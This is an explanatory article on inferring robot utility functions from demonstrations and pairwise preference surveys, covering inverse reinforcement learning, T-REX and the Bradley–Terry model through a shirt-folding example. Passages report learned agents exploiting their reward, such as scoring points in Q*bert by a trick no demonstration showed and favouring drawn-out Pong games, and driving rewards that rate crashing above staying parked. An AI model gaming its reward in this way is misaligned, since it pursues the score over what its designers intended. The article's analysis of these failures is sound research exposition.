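# Inferring a robot's utility function from demonstrations and pairwise preference surveys, and testing it against human judgement

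## What is a robot's utility function, and why learn it from people?

In robotics, a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome of a task a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that people prefer. Robotics papers more often call it a reward function, or a cost function when lower numbers are better. An engineer can write the rule by hand or fit it to recordings of people doing the task and their answers when asked which of two results is better.

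Robots have become better at folding clothes they have never seen. Sunday, an American company that builds household robots, announced in July 2026 that its ACT-2 model had reached 99.1% success on laundry in settings it had not trained for. In December, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported that the company's robot Memo had worked through 1,860 garments in 20 homes new to it, without remote control for 99.8% of the working time. A success rate counts the folds that passed but does not rank them. Two shirts may both pass even though one has a crooked sleeve and the other is a little too wide for the drawer. To choose between these results, the robot needs a standard for which is better.

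Recent folding experiments use quite different standards for success. *RARM* (2026) counts a fold as successful if the robot completes three stages in order and the final shape lies within a target footprint on the table. *ViVa* (2026) requires neat folding and a return to the basket within 300 seconds, while *WARP-RM* (2026) sets a limit of 240 seconds and requires the shirt to end up towards one corner of the workspace. *ALOE* (2026) comes closest to a utility function. A neatly folded garment scores 0, each step on the way scores −1, and certain mishaps, such as grasping several layers of cloth at once, carry a separate penalty. The total ranks a quick fold above a slow one, but two neat folds that took equally long score the same, however different they look. Someone also still has to decide what "neatly" means, which a learned utility function is supposed to supply.

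### Features, weights and the linear form

A state is the condition of the robot's surroundings at one moment, such as how the shirt is lying on the table. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over time, so it also records how the shirt got there. Features are measured properties of an outcome, such as the folded shirt's width or symmetry, that the utility function takes as input. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, either on video or by guiding the robot. A pairwise comparison is a person's answer when asked which of two outcomes is better, and a rater is a person who gives such answers.

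The simplest utility function in common use is linear:

U(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The following numbers for two folded shirts are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Shirt A | Shirt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, from 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Centimetres wider than the target | −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
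| Visible creases | −0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Utility** | | **5.9** | **6.1** |

Shirt A scores 9 − 1.5 − 1.6 = 5.9 and shirt B scores 7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 6.1, so B wins. With the other weights unchanged, A would win if the weight on symmetry were above 11. Fitting the function means finding weights under which the scores agree with what people did or chose. A rater who picks A over B constrains those weights. If the answer reflects a utility of this form, then 0.2 times the symmetry weight, plus 2 times the width weight, plus 3 times the crease weight, must be greater than zero.

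The same form works for whole trajectories. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) add up the features at every time step and apply the weights to the total, so the function can score how a robot arm moved as well as where it stopped.

A linear function commits its designer to fixed trade-offs between features. With the weights above, one crease lowers utility exactly as much as a 0.04 drop in symmetry, whether the shirt is otherwise perfect or a mess.

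### When do preferences fit on a scale of numbers?

A person's preferences may not fit any utility function, linear or otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the person's ordering exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good. They are transitive if a person who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A, which rules out cycles. If both conditions hold, we can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and use each option's rank as its utility.

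Reasonable comparisons can produce cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 is preferred to box 2 because its red ball is better, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue, with the other balls tied in each comparison. Someone comparing shirts could form a similar cycle from sleeves, collars and creases. Philosophers dispute whether such preferences are irrational. The best-known argument that they are is the money pump, in which a collector with cyclic preferences over three stamps pays ten cents for each swap and ends up with the stamp she started with and less money. Either way, any fitted utility function will get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, because three numbers can't each be larger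 than the next all the way round the cycle.

Failures of completeness are harder to notice, because a survey can hide them. If the form shows two shirts and offers no third option, raters have to pick one even when they have no view. A related problem arises when differences are too small to notice. In a standard example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so in a long series of cups, each with one more grain than the last, every cup seems as good as its neighbour, yet the first and the last are plainly different. The same problem can arise with shirts whose sleeves differ by a millimetre.

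The theorem may not apply to a complete and transitive ordering when outcomes vary continuously. For example, someone might give avoiding stains absolute priority over symmetry, so that no gain in symmetry could make up for the slightest extra stain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits the economist Gérard Debreu with proving that no standard utility function represents such preferences.

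### Order and size

A ranking determines the order of the utilities but not their sizes. If a rater ranks shirt C above B and B above A, then utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C fit the ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 1,000. An ordinal utility function represents only the order of the outcomes, while a cardinal one also represents the relative distances between them.

A robot needs more than a ranking of outcomes when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Suppose a cautious way of folding leads, with equal chances, to outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and a risky way to outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the cautious way looks better. But if the utilities are merely ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing the ranking. The risky way then averages 5 and looks better.

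Economists and philosophers measure the distances between outcomes by asking people about gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative distances are fixed. Surveys in which people only pick the better of two outcomes contain no lotteries, so models such as Bradley–Terry estimate the distances from how often people prefer one outcome to another, which requires an extra assumption about how people choose. Even cardinal utilities do not by themselves allow comparisons between people, because two raters may agree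 on every ranking and every gamble while one cares intensely about folding and the other hardly at all. Anyone who pools many raters' answers has to decide how much weight to give each rater.

### Scoring outcomes or copying movements

A robot could copy a person's movements without a utility function, but this causes problems when something changes. If it repeats the movements that folded a small T-shirt, its gripper will miss the fabric or grab the wrong part of the sleeve when the shirt is larger or lies at another angle.

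The robot's body raises a second difficulty, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. *DIRIGENt* (2025) traces it to work by Nehaniv and Dautenhahn in 2002. *Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer* (2019) describes a person who starts from some posture and passes through a series of subgoals. The robot must find actions for its own, possibly dissimilar, body that lead from a corresponding posture through corresponding subgoals. A human wrist and a two-fingered gripper do not bend in the same places, so it is often unclear which robot movement matches the human one. The problem also arises between robots. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the goal stays "lift the cup", changing the number of fingers can change which grasp succeeds.

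Scoring outcomes avoids the need to map between bodies. The table of shirts above doesn't refer to arms or joints, so robots with one arm or two can use the same function, and each can look for its own way to produce a high-scoring shirt. Manning's *Utility landscape*, a textbook chapter on a clothes-folding robot, recommends ranking states of the world for this reason, and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, did the same in their study of shirt folding. The score doesn't specify how to reach an outcome. Domae and colleagues find that goals and plans carry over between robots fairly easily but do not determine a physical motion, and much of the remaining work lies in calibration and in making stable contact with objects.

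Designers who want a robot to copy people can also avoid the correspondence problem. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) observes that many do so by having the person guide the robot's own arm or steer it remotely, so that the recording already shows the robot's own movements. *SARM* (2025) relies on 200 hours of T-shirt folding collected by remote control, but still uses a learned reward model. It trains one policy (the rule by which a robot picks its actions) to copy every recording, another to copy only a filtered, higher-quality subset, and two more whose copying draws on the reward model. Plain copying gives no extra weight to the demonstrations in which a person had to judge whether the shirt was flat enough to start folding.

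### Why hand-written functions go wrong

When an engineer chooses the weights in a utility function by hand, the function can rank outcomes in ways that few people would. The best-documented examples come from driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They studied ten of the reward functions closely, and for nine they could calculate the scores of two imaginary drives, one in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher, though hardly anyone would choose it. A sensible engineer could easily make this mistake. A function that rewards distance covered credits the crashed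 car with half a journey, so crashing scores higher than staying parked unless the penalty for a collision is larger than that credit.

The two remaining functions failed a test that depends on the size of the numbers. Knox and colleagues asked how risky a drive must be before the function rates it no better than leaving the car parked. For example, if parking scored 0, a completed trip 100 and a crash −50 (invented numbers), driving would break even when one trip in three succeeded, and a car that crashed on three trips out of five would still outscore a parked one. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision and found that none of the nine published functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still break even. Real-world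 safety standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

Light penalties for crashes can be defended, because a car that is still learning crashes often and may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but propose handling it separately, by keeping the true utility function fixed and adding a temporary training reward that fades as the driving improves.

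They also asked how the functions were designed. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear function, trained a car with it, watched the result and adjusted the weights or features until the driving looked satisfactory. Weights tuned this way suit the algorithm and conditions of the trial, and nobody knows what they will reward elsewhere. In 13 of the 19 publications, the function also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, even though a car may need to move over to avoid a cyclist. *ALOE*'s penalty for reflattening a garment partway through folding seems to me to be similar, because a robot loses points for fixing a bad fold by starting again.

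The complaint still held in 2024, when *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found that the design of reward functions for driving received too little attention. Learning the weights from people removes much of the guesswork, but an engineer usually still picks the features. Palan and colleagues, for instance, assume that the list of features is available from the start. A property missing from the list can't receive a weight, so if no feature describes the collar, more answers about shirts won't help.

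### Testing a learned function

Knox and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had found no research on how to measure how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects. For a learned function, part of the check is statistical. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model with a different part of the data left out, then tests it on that part. With comparisons of folded shirts, one might fit the weights to nine tenths of the data, predict the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has been used as the test.

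A function can pass that check and still reflect the taste of the few people who supplied the data. So any learned utility function raises three questions. Does it fit the demonstrations and comparisons it was learned from? Does it hold for new cases? Do people agree when it ranks one outcome above another?

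## What do demonstrations reveal about what people want?

A video of someone folding a shirt shows cloth, hands and a table, but not the person's preference for a flat, square shirt. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) count utility among the things that shape a scene without being visible in its pixels. Researchers infer utility from demonstrations in two main ways. They can treat a demonstration as a ranking of states, or use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a utility function under which the person's behaviour was good or nearly good.

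### Reading a video as a ranking

People seldom work to make things worse. If a video shows someone spending a minute on a crumpled shirt and leaving it folded, we can reasonably assume that she prefers it folded. The finished state then outranks the starting state, which gives one ranked pair per video. If we also assume that she made steady progress, every later state outranks every earlier one, and a video cut into m states yields m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Ten states give 45 pairs and a hundred give 4,950. These pairs overlap heavily, so 4,950 pairs from one video are much less informative than 4,950 from separate videos.

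In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) built a method on this assumption and tried it on folding clothes. They judge a candidate utility function by Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. Each pair of states counts +1 if the function scores the later state higher, −1 if lower and 0 for a tie, and the correlation is the average. If a function gives four successive states the utilities 1, 3, 2 and 4, utility rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Fitting the function raises the correlation for the demonstrations and lowers it for sequences the model generates.

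Order matters in folding. People normally fold in both sleeves of a T-shirt or sweater before they fold it in half. Two videos that contain the same states in a different order have identical average features, so a method that uses only averages can't distinguish them, but their rank correlations can differ.

### When later is not better

The assumption of steady progress fails whenever a person has to undo a step. Someone who notices a trapped sleeve halfway through folding a shirt will open it and start again, and the pairs from that stretch of video rank the open shirt above the half-folded one. In a milder case, from the folding task in *RARM*, two robot arms turn the shirt by 45 degrees after the first fold to line it up for the next one. The turn is useful, but it doesn't change the shirt's width or symmetry, so no function of those features can rank the later state higher.

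*SARM* describes a problem with labeling progress by elapsed time. Flattening a shirt may take two movements or ten, depending on how it landed, so the same fully flattened shirt can receive a progress score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers instead had annotators split each video into steps, and gave each step its average share of the total time. If flattening takes 40% of the time on average (an invented figure), the end of flattening scores 0.4 in every video, however long it took. Annotators also marked serious mistakes, such as a gripper hitting the table hard or a movement done entirely in reverse, and the researchers left those recordings out. Much of the ordering therefore came from people who already knew how a shirt should be folded.

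With this extra labour, SARM's model correctly classified 35 of 36 runs by real robots as successes, partial successes or failures. VLC, an earlier model whose training encourages scores to rise through each video, correctly classified all 12 successes but none of the 12 partial successes or 12 failures, as we would expect if its scores rise whatever happens to the shirt. When the researchers used SARM's scores to choose which parts of the recordings a robot should copy, the robot folded crumpled T-shirts in 67% of attempts, compared with none with plain copying. When the shirts started flat, the figures were 83% and 8%.

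Even comparing the start and finish of a demonstration can mislead, because people also change things they don't care about. In an example from *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019), someone moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The box ends up in storage, but she may only have wanted it out of the way. Huang and colleagues filmed 96 demonstrations of 24 cooking tasks, each with an object blocking one of the steps. When they treated every condition true in the last frame as part of the goal, they found 98% of the conditions the person had intended. But only 31% of the conditions they included were intended, and they never got the whole goal exactly right.

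Their own method compares the path the object took with two efficient routes, one into storage and one that only clears the way. If the box went well beyond the point where it stopped blocking the bowl, the person probably wanted it in storage. With this comparison, 88% of the listed items were intended, and the method recovered the exact goal in 47% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the method still failed more than half the time. The test used a mock kitchen with a known list of possible goals, and the method assumes that demonstrators are making their aims clear.

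### Matching the teacher's features

We can also learn from what the person in a demonstration chose not to do. She could have folded the shirt in half first, or left it on the bed. If her choice was better than those options, we get ranked pairs without assuming steady progress, but the video doesn't show the options she rejected. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) generates alternatives and looks for weights under which the expert's behavior scores higher than all of them.

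The method relies on feature expectations. For a given policy, these are the total amounts of each feature that a run collects on average, with later steps counting for less:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here π is the policy, E means the average over many runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the contribution of later steps. Since utility is linear in the features, the expected utility of a policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected utility, whatever the weights are. A robot can do as well as its teacher by matching the teacher's feature expectations, without learning the teacher's weights.

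The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights that make the expert beat every policy found so far by the widest margin, keeping the weight vector's length at most 1.
4. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

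Step 3 is the calculation behind a support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within the tolerance of the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown utility function, provided that function is linear in the chosen features. A designer can then inspect the policies and pick one. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is limited and that the number of demonstrations needed grows only a little faster than the number of features. On a 128-by-128 grid, their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct copying needed.

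The researchers also tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that meant hitting as many other cars as possible. The nasty driver spent 11.7% of the time in collision, and the learned policy spent 13.3%. For the nice style, the figures were zero and 0.01%. The researchers picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds. They had no true utility function to compare against, so they judged the match by how the driving looked.

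The weights are less reliable than the driving they produce. In one style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any in the way. The weight on collisions was very slightly positive (0.0094, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane), as if the driver slightly preferred to crash. Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the weights are correct, because the weights only need to produce the right behaviour.

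### Maximum entropy fitting

Feature matching usually has more than one solution. When a teacher is imperfect, many mixtures of policies can reproduce her averages, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that spreads probability as evenly as possible over trajectories while still matching the averages. It expresses no preference between trajectories beyond what the matching requires. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

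P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z

where φ(τ) is the total of the features along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories of equal utility are equally likely, and each extra point of utility multiplies the probability by about 2.7. In other words, people usually do what they prefer, and they make small mistakes more often than large ones. The formula is exact when actions have predictable results. For settings with chance outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on how people behave.

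Fitting means finding the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is simple:

gradient = average features of the demonstrations − average features the model expects

If people's folds are straighter on average than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on straightness. When the two averages match, the gradient is zero and the fitting stops.

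Here is one update with invented numbers. The straightness feature is 1 if a shirt comes out straight and 0 if it comes out crooked, and the crease feature is 1 if it comes out creased and 0 if it comes out smooth. Out of ten demonstrations, eight produce a straight shirt and three produce a creased one, so the demonstrated averages are 0.8 and 0.3. With both weights at zero, the model assigns equal probability to all four outcomes, so both expected averages are 0.5. Subtracting these from the demonstrated averages gives a gradient of +0.3 for straightness and −0.2 for creases. With a step size of 1, these become the new weights.

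| Outcome | Demonstrated | Before | After one update | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, smooth | 60% | 25% | 32% | 56% |
| Straight, creased | 20% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| Crooked, smooth | 10% | 25% | 23% | 14% |
| Crooked, creased | 10% | 25% | 19% | 6% |

After the update, the model expects averages of 0.57 and 0.45, so the next gradient is smaller (+0.23 and −0.15). Repeating the step leads to weights of about 1.39 and −0.85. The model's averages then match those of the demonstrations exactly, but its probabilities for individual outcomes do not. It gives crooked, creased shirts a 6% chance, although they made up 10% of the demonstrations, because two weights cannot capture that the two faults tend to occur together. The engineer would have to add a feature for that.

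Real tasks have far too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, adding up the value of everything that could follow each state. They then work forwards from the start to find how often the model visits each state, and use those frequencies to calculate the expected features.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model learned how much weight the drivers gave to road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After training on 20% of the usable trips, it predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance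 on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. The drivers evidently cared about more than time, though the learned weights still missed a good part of why they chose their routes.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces later versions beyond road maps, from small grid worlds seen as pixels to simulated robots that move continuously.

### Why behaviour underdetermines utility

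A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration if the only test is whether the behaviour was optimal. Maximum entropy fitting normally rejects this function because equal utilities would lead people to act at random, but that rejection relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

More sensible functions can also fit the demonstrations equally well. Someone who always produces shirt A from the earlier table, and never shirt B, might give symmetry a weight of 12 or 1,200. In the maximum entropy model, larger weights mean more consistent choices, but a consistent folder may have strong preferences or just steady hands. The person in the worked example, who made straight folds four times as often as crooked ones, may care a lot and be clumsy, or care a little and be skilled.

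In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a utility function and a planner, which covers everything between wanting something and doing it, including skill, bias and error. They show that any utility function is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

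A man who always folds shirts with the left sleeve a centimetre longer than the right may be a skilled folder who likes lopsided shirts, or a clumsy one who wants them symmetrical. He could even want the shirts as messy as possible and be very bad at making a mess. Watching him for longer won't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

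Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the utility function together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Some absurd explanations need hardly anything more, so they are among the shortest. For example, the person might want nothing and act from fixed habit, or she might want, at every moment, exactly the movement she is making. Reversing both the utility function and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

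A realistic explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe human error in detail. For example, it would have to cover anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about length as a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which a favoured explanation takes a single character.

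The result is less alarming for laundry than it sounds, because we all assume that people who fold shirts don't want them crumpled. But that assumption doesn't come from the videos. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, because we routinely judge what others want and often agree. The rule that finished states outrank starting states is another normative assumption. It rules out the possibility that the person folding wants a mess before the utility function is fitted.

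### More environments, priors and models of error

If people act optimally, watching them in several environments helps. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour across a sufficiently wide class of environments removes this kind of ambiguity, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant or changing the units. An example that Xie and colleagues take from earlier work shows how. An agent should reach a goal worth 1 point without first entering a bad state. When a certain probability in the environment is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 for the bad state makes the agent avoid it. When the probability is 0.3, the penalty must exceed 0.48. A demonstration in the first environment therefore leaves a penalty of 0.2 possible, and one in the second rules it out. Xie and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that a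 robot that learned a penalty of 0.2 in the first environment would misbehave in the second.

Extra environments can't reveal whether a person is acting optimally, so that information has to come from elsewhere. One option is a prior, which sets how plausible each utility function is before any data arrive. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning combines such a prior with the demonstrations and keeps a range of candidate functions instead of choosing one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this approach has not scaled to large problems the way maximum entropy methods have. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a general preference for simplicity is not enough, so the prior must include some view of what people tend to want.

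The other option is to model human error. Maximum entropy fitting does this in a basic way by treating mistakes as random. This works for occasional slips but fails when the same mistake keeps happening. If the left sleeve is too long in every demonstration, a feature that measures sleeve length will get a weight that favours long left sleeves. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with preferences. This is more realistic, but each new kind of error adds another possible explanation for the same behaviour.

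Attitudes to risk cause a similar ambiguity even when everything else is known. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) assume that the observer already knows how outcomes are scored and wants to learn how the person feels about gambling with the total score. They use "utility function" more narrowly, for the curve that describes this attitude. In their example, one action leads to a total of 2, 1.5 or 1 with chances of 10%, 50% and 40%, and another leads to 1.5 or 1 with chances of 80% and 20%. The averages are 1.35 and 1.4, so a person who picks the first action is not neutral about risk. But if we value a total of 2 at 2 and a total of 1 at 1, any value for 1.5 above 1 and up to 1.33 explains the choice. The demonstration also contains no information about totals that could not have occurred. Lazzati and Metelli consider it harder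 and more interesting to learn the scores and the attitude to risk together.

### Doing better than the teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a utility function by which the teacher did well, so a poor teacher can easily produce a poor robot. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* by adding a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. If ten shirts get steadily straighter as the ranking goes up, a robot can infer that a shirt straighter than any it has been shown would be better still. A ranking also rules out the constant function, which cannot explain why any demonstration is better than another.

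Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to score each moment of a demonstration so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. Twelve demonstrations contain only 66 pairs, which is little data for a neural network, so Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into short clips and assumed that a clip from a better demonstration is usually better than a clip from a worse one. For most of the Atari video games they tested, they used 6,000 pairs of clips in which the clip from the better game started no earlier than the other clip. This favours scores that rise as a game goes on. They hid the points and number of lives shown on the screen so that the network couldn't base its scores on them. A second program then learned to play, or to move a simulated robot, by maximising the learned scores.

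Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations with software agents saved partway through training, and ranked them by their true scores. Some of the results are below, measured in distance travelled for the simulated robots and points for the games.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot, worst 9 demonstrations | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Hopper robot, worst 9 demonstrations | 3.7 | 15.1 |
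| Ant robot, worst 40 demonstrations | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games, counting the best of three training runs for each. Two methods that imitate the demonstrations directly usually did no better than the average demonstration. T-REX scored zero in the remaining game, Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies.

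When the player scored highly, the network had not always learned what the game rewards. In Q*bert, the network's scores tracked the true scores poorly beyond the range of the demonstrations, but the player earned points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the network learned to favour long games with no clear winner.

Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations solely by the order in which the learner produced them, assuming that later attempts were better than earlier ones. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most of the robot tests. The hopper travelled 10.7, compared with 15.1 under the true ranking, but still went well beyond its best demonstration. The ant again failed badly.

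When trained on demonstrations by human beginners, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It lost in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, both of which involve mazes and competing objectives. Brown and colleagues then asked paid online workers to rank the software demonstrations, collecting six answers for each pair of videos. The majority picked the higher-scoring demonstration in 88% of the usable pairs for Breakout but only 59% for Enduro, a racing game. Guessing would have given about 50%. T-REX trained on these answers still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro it scored almost nothing, compared with 587 points when trained on the true rankings.

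## How do answers to “which is better?” become a utility function?

People can help build a utility function for a task they can't do themselves. Someone who has never folded a shirt neatly or steered a robot arm can still pick the better of two results. The quality of the answers varies, though, as Brown and colleagues found with their online workers, and it depends a lot on what raters see and how the survey words the question.

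### What raters see

Photographs are enough for a survey when only the result matters. Kingston and Egerstedt (2009), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, showed 13 people photographs of two apples and an orange, and asked which apple looked more like the orange. They asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people's marks are reliable only among things they judged at about the same time, a problem psychologists call batch effects. A shirt that gets 7 in the morning might get 5 after several excellent ones.

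To compare movements, people need a video or a drawing. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people watched clips of simulated robots side by side, with separate controls for each clip, and compared 50 pairs for each of two tasks. *CRED* (2026) drew each trajectory as an arrow over a picture of the surroundings. An arrow is quick to read, but it shows the route better than the speed or smoothness.

Raters can easily miss things in a video. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, then asked them to talk through recordings of their sessions. One participant had not noticed a can hitting the table. Another at first thought the robot must never knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can without trouble, so his early and late answers followed different standards. A third called the work "incredibly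 tedious".

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface that marks moments such as collisions, highlights unusual measurements, starts with pairs that differ clearly and suggests breaks. They tested it on 42 people, who each compared 105 pairs and saw ten of them a second time without being told. People repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time with an ordinary side-by-side display and 89% of the time with the new interface, though the new interface took them about 31 minutes instead of 22. Both groups felt about equally confident, so confidence is a poor guide to consistency. However, highlighting collisions may also lead people to give them more weight than they otherwise would.

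### Which pairs, and on which side?

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Lyu and colleagues used 30 videos, which make 435 pairs, too many for one sitting. A researcher can draw pairs at random, as Kingston and Egerstedt did, or balance them so that every item appears equally often. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) used balanced pairs to compare two ways of recording demonstrations. For each of 11 tasks, the researchers paired 15 clips from one method with 15 from the other in three random rounds, never repeating a pair. They divided the pairs evenly among ten raters, who did not know which method had produced each clip.

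Position can sway answers too. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, points out that people are less likely to click a link far down a page of search results, however relevant it is. Two shirts side by side leave less room for this, but a tired rater may still favour the one on the left. Survey software therefore usually randomises which shirt goes on the left, for each pair and each rater, and records the positions. Any habit of picking the left then helps each shirt about equally often, but it still adds noise, which makes preferences look weaker than they are. An analyst can also estimate the habit by adding a constant for the left-hand position to the model.

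### Allowing "equal"

Leaving out an "equal" option does little harm when many raters judge each pair, because guesses split about evenly and the analyst can see that the shirts are nearly equal. With only one answer per pair, the analyst can't tell a guess from a preference.

The hand-centric study gave raters a slider from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference. The new method's clips won 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those with a winner, so about 13% must have been ties. Reporting only one of these percentages can make the same answers look noticeably stronger or weaker.

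Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, built ties into the model of choice. They assume that there is a smallest difference people can perceive, δ, and that raters often answer "about equal" when two utilities are close:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (U(A) − U(B))))

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 1 and shirt A 0.2 points better than shirt B, the chance of answering "A" is 31%, "B" 23% and "about equal" 46%. If δ is 0, the chance of a tie is zero and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

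### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. For a linear utility function, it takes this form:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(a) − φ(b))))

The chance that a person picks the option with higher utility depends only on the difference in utility between the two options. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. This is the maximum entropy formula for demonstrations, applied to a choice between two outcomes.

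As with demonstrations, we look for the weights that make the data most probable. We multiply the probabilities of all the answers or, more conveniently, add their logarithms. To improve the weights, we take the winner's features minus the loser's for each answer, multiply by the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer, and sum the results. The less probable an answer was under the model, therefore, the more it changes the weights.

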